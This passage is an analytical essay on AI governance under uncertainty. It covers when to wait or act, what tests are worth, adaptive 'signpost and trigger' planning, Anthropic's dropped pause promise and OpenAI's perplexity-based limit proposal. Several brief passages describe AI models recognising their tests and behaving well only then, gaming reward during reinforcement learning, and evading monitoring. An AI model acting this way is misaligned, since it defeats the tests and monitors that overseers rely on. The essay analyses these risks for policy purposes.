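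Waiting can also allow others to take irreversible steps. When a legislature postpones a law on AI until it knows more, companies go on releasing products, and the public and other industries come to depend on them. Suppose a law would cost 10 units and has an even chance of being needed, in which case it would prevent harm costing 60. Passing it now costs 10. If the legislature could learn whether the law was needed and still pass it next year, waiting would cost only 5 on average. But if there is more than a 20% chance that companies will by then be powerful enough to block the law, it is better to pass it now. If the law turned out to be unnecessary, a clause ending it after two years unless legislators renewed it would keep the mistake from becoming permanent.

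Knowledge may also come too late to be useful. Ord, writing for Forethought, warns that if a government waits until it is certain when transformative AI will arrive, it will probably have time only for knee-jerk responses, which are among the bluntest and least effective.

Pauses can also close options. Bostrom warns that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it matters. Chips and algorithms may keep improving while large training runs are stopped, causing AI to advance explosively when they resume. A tightly enforced global ban might become permanent, since AI development could not continue anywhere. Those in charge might also postpone a launch each time its date arrived. A pause by the leading company alone would end when a competitor caught up, so it is less likely to become permanent but provides only limited time.

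### Which preparations and research to buy

Some preparations are worthwhile because they make decisions easier to reverse. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, halving the chance that a sector gets stuck with a harmful technology also halves the expected loss that holds back adoption. A hospital whose staff can still work without AI can therefore adopt it sooner and give it up more easily. Developers can get a similar benefit by releasing a system to a few users first and keeping the older version running.

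Other preparations raise q, the chance of learning in time. Suppose a testing laboratory would raise it from 10% to 50%. If waiting reduces the gain by 10, a government without a laboratory should release the system at once, for an average gain of 10. With a laboratory, it should wait, for an average gain of 30, so the laboratory is worth up to 20. But if waiting reduces the gain by 40, the government should release the system at once either way, and the laboratory is worth nothing. Building the laboratory before the system is ready could shorten the wait enough to make it useful.

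RAND's Freedom of Action strategy applies this thinking to a whole country, though keeping many options open at once can be expensive. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much spending might be justified. Given the value Americans usually place on their lives, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing, provided the money actually reduces the risk.

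Research has this kind of value only if some possible result would change the decision. The next table shows the most the government in the deploy-or-wait example should pay for each of several tests, ignoring any delay.

| Test | Worth |
|---|---|
| Always reveals the truth | 60 |
| Passes 90% of safe systems and catches 80% of dangerous ones | 41 |
| Passes every safe system and catches half of dangerous ones | 30 |
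| Passes 60% of safe systems and catches 45% of dangerous ones | 0 |

The last test provides some evidence, but too little to change the decision, because even after a failure, releasing the system would be slightly better on average than blocking it.

Deception by the AI can greatly reduce a test's value. If dangerous systems recognised about half of their tests, as OpenAI's Astra did, and always behaved well when they did, the second test in the table would catch only 40% of these systems, and its value would fall from 41 to 17. The government might then do better to pay for tests that are harder to recognise than for more tests of the same kind.

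Learning how quickly safety work reduces risk may be especially valuable for deciding when to launch superintelligence. With an initial risk of 50%, Bostrom's formula gives an immediate launch if safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, but a wait of more than nine years if it removes 10%. Researchers could get some evidence by planting known faults in today's models and timing how long other teams take to find and fix them. This would not measure progress on faults that nobody knows how to plant.

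In another version of Bostrom's model, developers test the finished system repeatedly and decide after each result whether to launch or keep working. Unlike a fixed launch date, this lets them launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

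## Writing plans that change with the evidence

A government can pay for excellent tests and still not act on the results, because by the time a bad result arrives, customers may depend on the system and ministers may have promised the growth it would bring. An adaptive plan reduces this risk by setting out what planners will do now, what they will monitor, and how they will respond to any changes they see. Flood planners have long written such plans, and AI companies began writing their own in 2023.

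### Adaptive pathways

*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) describes the widely used planning method of that name, which Dutch water researchers developed. The method starts from the fact that nobody knows how long a policy will keep working. In DAPP, an action reaches an adaptation tipping point when it stops meeting its goal, as a sea wall does when the sea rises too far for it to protect a town. Planners can often work out what conditions would cause this, such as half a metre of sea-level rise, without knowing when those conditions will arrive.

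Suppose a government wants to find dangerous abilities in AI models before companies release them. Its planners could apply the method as follows.

1. Choose an immediate action. The government opens a laboratory that tests models which companies hand over voluntarily.
2. Find the tipping point. The laboratory needs six weeks for each model, so it fails once models arrive faster than that.
3. Map the alternatives. The government could put inspectors inside the companies or negotiate a treaty that caps what AI can do. Haasnoot and colleagues draw the options like a metro map, with a line for each action and stations where planners can change lines.
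4. Pick signposts, which in this method are measurements to track. One is the number of models waiting for a test.
5. Set a trigger for each signpost, such as three models waiting at once.
6. Name the next action and who will start it. Here the interior ministry begins hiring inspectors.
7. Work out when each path closes. A treaty that relies on inspecting large data centres stops being enforceable once small sites can train the models it forbids. If negotiations would take three years, they have to begin at least three years before that.

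The website Uncertain Futures also includes contingency actions in its outline of the method, to keep the chosen path workable. For example, the laboratory might train spare testers so that one resignation doesn't create a backlog.

The Environment Agency took a similar approach to London's flood defences in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012. The Thames Barrier closes to keep high tides out of the city. The agency wants to keep closures to about 50 a year so that engineers have time to maintain the barrier, but it reached that number in the winter of 2013–14 alone. As the sea rises, the barrier will have to close more often unless the agency raises the river walls upstream, which would allow the barrier to stay open during smaller high tides.

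In 2012, the agency deferred choosing a replacement for the barrier. It maintained the existing defences, tracked ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the walls, and promised a full review every ten years. After the first review, it brought forward the deadline for raising the upstream walls by 15 years, to 2050. It also set 2040 as the date for choosing what will protect London at the end of the century, because the chosen defences have to be working by 2070. London can allow 30 years for planning and construction because the sea rises slowly and tide gauges measure it well.

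### Setting off the alarm early enough

A trigger has to come early enough for people to detect the change, decide what to do and do it before the harm occurs. AI leaves much less time for this than sea-level rise does. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold during a response that takes 12 months.

The trigger should be no higher than H ÷ 2^(R/d), where H is the time horizon at which the danger begins, R is the response time and d is the doubling time. As an illustration, the table applies this to a danger that begins when AI can do tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, or about a working year.

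| Time needed to respond | Trigger if horizons double every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,490 hours | 1,120 hours | 710 hours |
| 6 months | 1,100 hours | 630 hours | 250 hours |
| 12 months | 610 hours | 200 hours | 31 hours |
| 24 months | 190 hours | 20 hours | Half an hour |

Public models had reached 27 hours by November, so at the recent pace, a government that needs two years to respond should already have started. If it could cut that time to one year by passing the law and approving the money in advance, it could wait until AI reached 200 hours, with less risk of acting on a false alarm.

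The pace is uncertain. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated the same tenfold annual growth, up from about threefold before 2024, and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no sign of slowing yet. A planner should set the trigger for the fastest pace that seems plausible, because a change of pace takes time to notice. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from many tests on a single scale. In simulations with invented data, this method reliably detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. If time horizons began doubling every 1.8 months, they would grow two- to threefold before analysts noticed.

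Outsiders lose more time if they test only released models. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, longer than one doubling time.

### Triggers for rethinking a timeline

Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make governments reconsider plans that assume AGI will arrive late. One is AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

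If "several weeks" means two working weeks, or 80 hours, public models would reach the first trigger around May 2027 at the recent pace. AI would then need about 17 more months to reach year-long tasks, enough for a 12-month response. If "several weeks" means four weeks, only 13 months would be left. A planner would also have to specify how often the AI must succeed, because METR's figures measure the length of tasks that a model completes half the time.

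The trigger for research automation is harder to define. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks in October, so on one reading AI has almost reached the trigger. On a stricter reading, AI would also have to do half the work of deciding what to study, and it has shown much less skill at that. Half is a sensible threshold because it would come before most of the possible acceleration. If AI does half the work and people still have to do the rest, research can go at most twice as fast, but if AI does 90%, it can go up to ten times as fast. However, only the companies can measure their own automation well, and Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to publish figures that might help competitors or attract regulators.

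Both triggers would set off a review, which adds to the time needed to decide. Governments could save months by agreeing beforehand on what they will do if the review confirms the signal.

Evaluators may also run out of long tasks to test models on. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. Once a model passes nearly every test, evaluators can no longer show that it is below the trigger. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over $1 million.

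### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Several AI companies have made if-then commitments, which state what a company will do if its models become capable of something dangerous. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how a company might check for one such ability. Novices try to carry out the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with an AI model and some without, and testers measure how much the model helps.

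Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards at each capability threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next threshold. The policy specified the early safeguards in detail but left those for much more capable models largely undefined.

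According to Anthropic (2026), the company had hoped the policy would push its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and encourage rivals to adopt similar rules. Each time a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. The company already expected that it could not meet some of the later requirements alone, and hoped governments would be helping by then.

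Some of this happened. Anthropic built filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and it turned on the stricter safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and governments later began to require them by law.

Anthropic gives three reasons why the rest did not. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but its own doubts made it hard to persuade anyone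 else.

The company also found that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. One company might also be unable to meet the highest requirements on its own. According to a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, the level of security needed against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

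On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy rather than define the later safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, which it thought would defeat the purpose. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if others do not. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

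Anthropic has replaced the old promise with public safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It still commits to delay in two cases, both involving a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

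Anthropic's first promise was simpler. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to pause training temporarily whenever its models' growth outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a member of Anthropic's board defended the change as an alternative to tying the company to the mast. But Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change his mind. Competitors' progress was the most predictable source of pressure on Anthropic's promise, and the company gave the promise up before having to keep it under that pressure.

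The defence is stronger on honesty. A company that expects to break a promise does better to say so early than to keep it on paper, since others may be relying on it. Holden Karnofsky had also argued, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), that early commitments should be open to revision. He compares them to the first rough version of a product, which a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions. Anthropic does well on frequency, having issued three further versions by the end of May 2026. But each revision also makes it harder for outsiders to know which promises will still be in place when they matter.

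In assumption-based planning terms, the original policy rested on the assumption that others would be cooperating by the time the later thresholds were reached. The promise to pause was a hedge in case they were not. Anthropic withdrew it after concluding that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe.

### Who decides that a trigger has gone off

Under the February policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks, the board and a separate trust must approve it too. The policy requires outside review of the risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information.

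In November, METR estimated that research at Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's threshold for speeding up research is defined as a twofold pace. Days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model had not crossed this threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's findings left no room for confidence in that judgement. METR's figure was for a stronger internal model, but Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close. He agreed with Anthropic's decisions on biology and misalignment, and thinks the company usually decides well, but complained that nobody outside the company knew what result would have crossed the biology threshold.

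Anthropic has slowed down since February without a binding promise. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while it improved security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check whether it keeps the 14-day rule. The article accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic had mentioned one in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

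Fourteen days is also short for its purpose. Anthropic's own policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, with evaluators working inside each one and a public agency setting capability thresholds. This would take the decision to go ahead away from the companies that gain from it, though Amodei suggests no values for the thresholds.

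People can put off action indefinitely if a plan's trigger has no specific threshold. Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that he asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Anthropic also weakens its promise to delay while it has a "significant" lead by not specifying how large that lead must be.

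A government can force a company to act, but if it hasn't said what would trigger its action, it can be just as hard to plan around. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order that June disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026), which recounts the withdrawal, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Unlike Anthropic's own promise, the withdrawal was binding. But there is no published threshold that a company could stay below to avoid another withdrawal, and no written rule for other governments to copy.

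### OpenAI's proposed limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger that all the leading companies could share. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* bases the trigger on perplexity, a measurement from pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. At each point in a text it has not seen before, the model gives a probability p to the word or fragment that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

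GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test text, its own code. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve important open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gives to the right answer rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

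Companies would agree not to train models below a stated loss until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by finding a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Unlike most tests, loss remained informative as one benchmark after another became too easy. It also applies no matter how much of the research AI does.

Pachocki's proposal to tie AI limits to perplexity has a signpost but so far no trigger. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit or date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the proposal also did not specify the monitoring milestone or who would verify it.

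Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models with their scores on an index that combines many tests.

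| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. It would also have missed most of two years' progress. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier.

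A limit could fail to capture what companies have already done, and it could also change what they do next. Kaplan expects developers to train smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals if its practice tasks are flawed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that companies might also spend the pause finding better training methods, then advance faster when it ended. Each company measures loss on its own text, so it could make its figures look better or worse by changing that text.

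Thresholds based on computing power have a similar weakness. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used less than that to train most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier.

Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone, which OpenAI did not propose. Pachocki said one weakness of loss is that it leaves out later training, and wanted to use it with other measures. Kaplan's list of measures includes a capability index, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up research. The two companies agree on using several measures but have not yet agreed on which ones or how to combine them.

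The rule for combining several measures affects both how many dangerous models are caught and how many safe ones are stopped. Suppose each of three independent measures detects 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If any one of them is enough to stop development, the system catches 97% of dangerous models but also stops 27% of safe ones. If all three have to agree, it stops almost no safe models but catches only 34% of dangerous ones. Requiring two out of three catches 78% and stops about 3%. Companies under commercial pressure have a reason to require all three, because that rule stops development least often.

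Competition makes it hard for a laboratory to adopt any of these versions alone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the company's September pause in training as a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

### A completed trigger

Suppose a government wants inspectors working inside every leading AI company before AI can complete year-long projects by itself. It needs 12 months: two to confirm the measurement, two to decide, and eight to hire, vet and place the inspectors. To allow for faster progress, its planners assume that time horizons will double every three months, or four times in 12 months. They therefore divide 2,000 hours, about a year of work, by 16 and set the trigger at 125 hours. At the pace METR measured, public models would reach the trigger around July 2027, and the government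 would have about 14 months to respond. The companies' internal models would probably reach it sooner.

| Question to settle in advance | The government's answer |
|---|---|
| What harm must the response precede? | AI that completes year-long projects with nobody outside the company watching |
| What will people measure? | The longest tasks that any company's best model, released or not, completes half the time |
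| What value sets off the response? | 125 hours |
| What if the measure stops working? | The response also begins if evaluators can no longer show that a model is below 125 hours, or if research at any company reaches three times its historical pace |
| Who decides that it has happened? | An independent evaluator with access to unreleased models and no financial stake in the companies |
| What happens next? | Money that the legislature has already approved becomes available, and hiring starts within 30 days |
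| Who can stop it? | Only the minister, who must publish reasons, and for no more than 60 days |
| How does it survive competition? | It applies to all the leading companies on the same day |
| When does the path close? | When a company can train an equally capable model at a site that inspectors cannot find or enter |
| When will planners revise it? | Every three months, and at once if time horizons start doubling faster than every three months |
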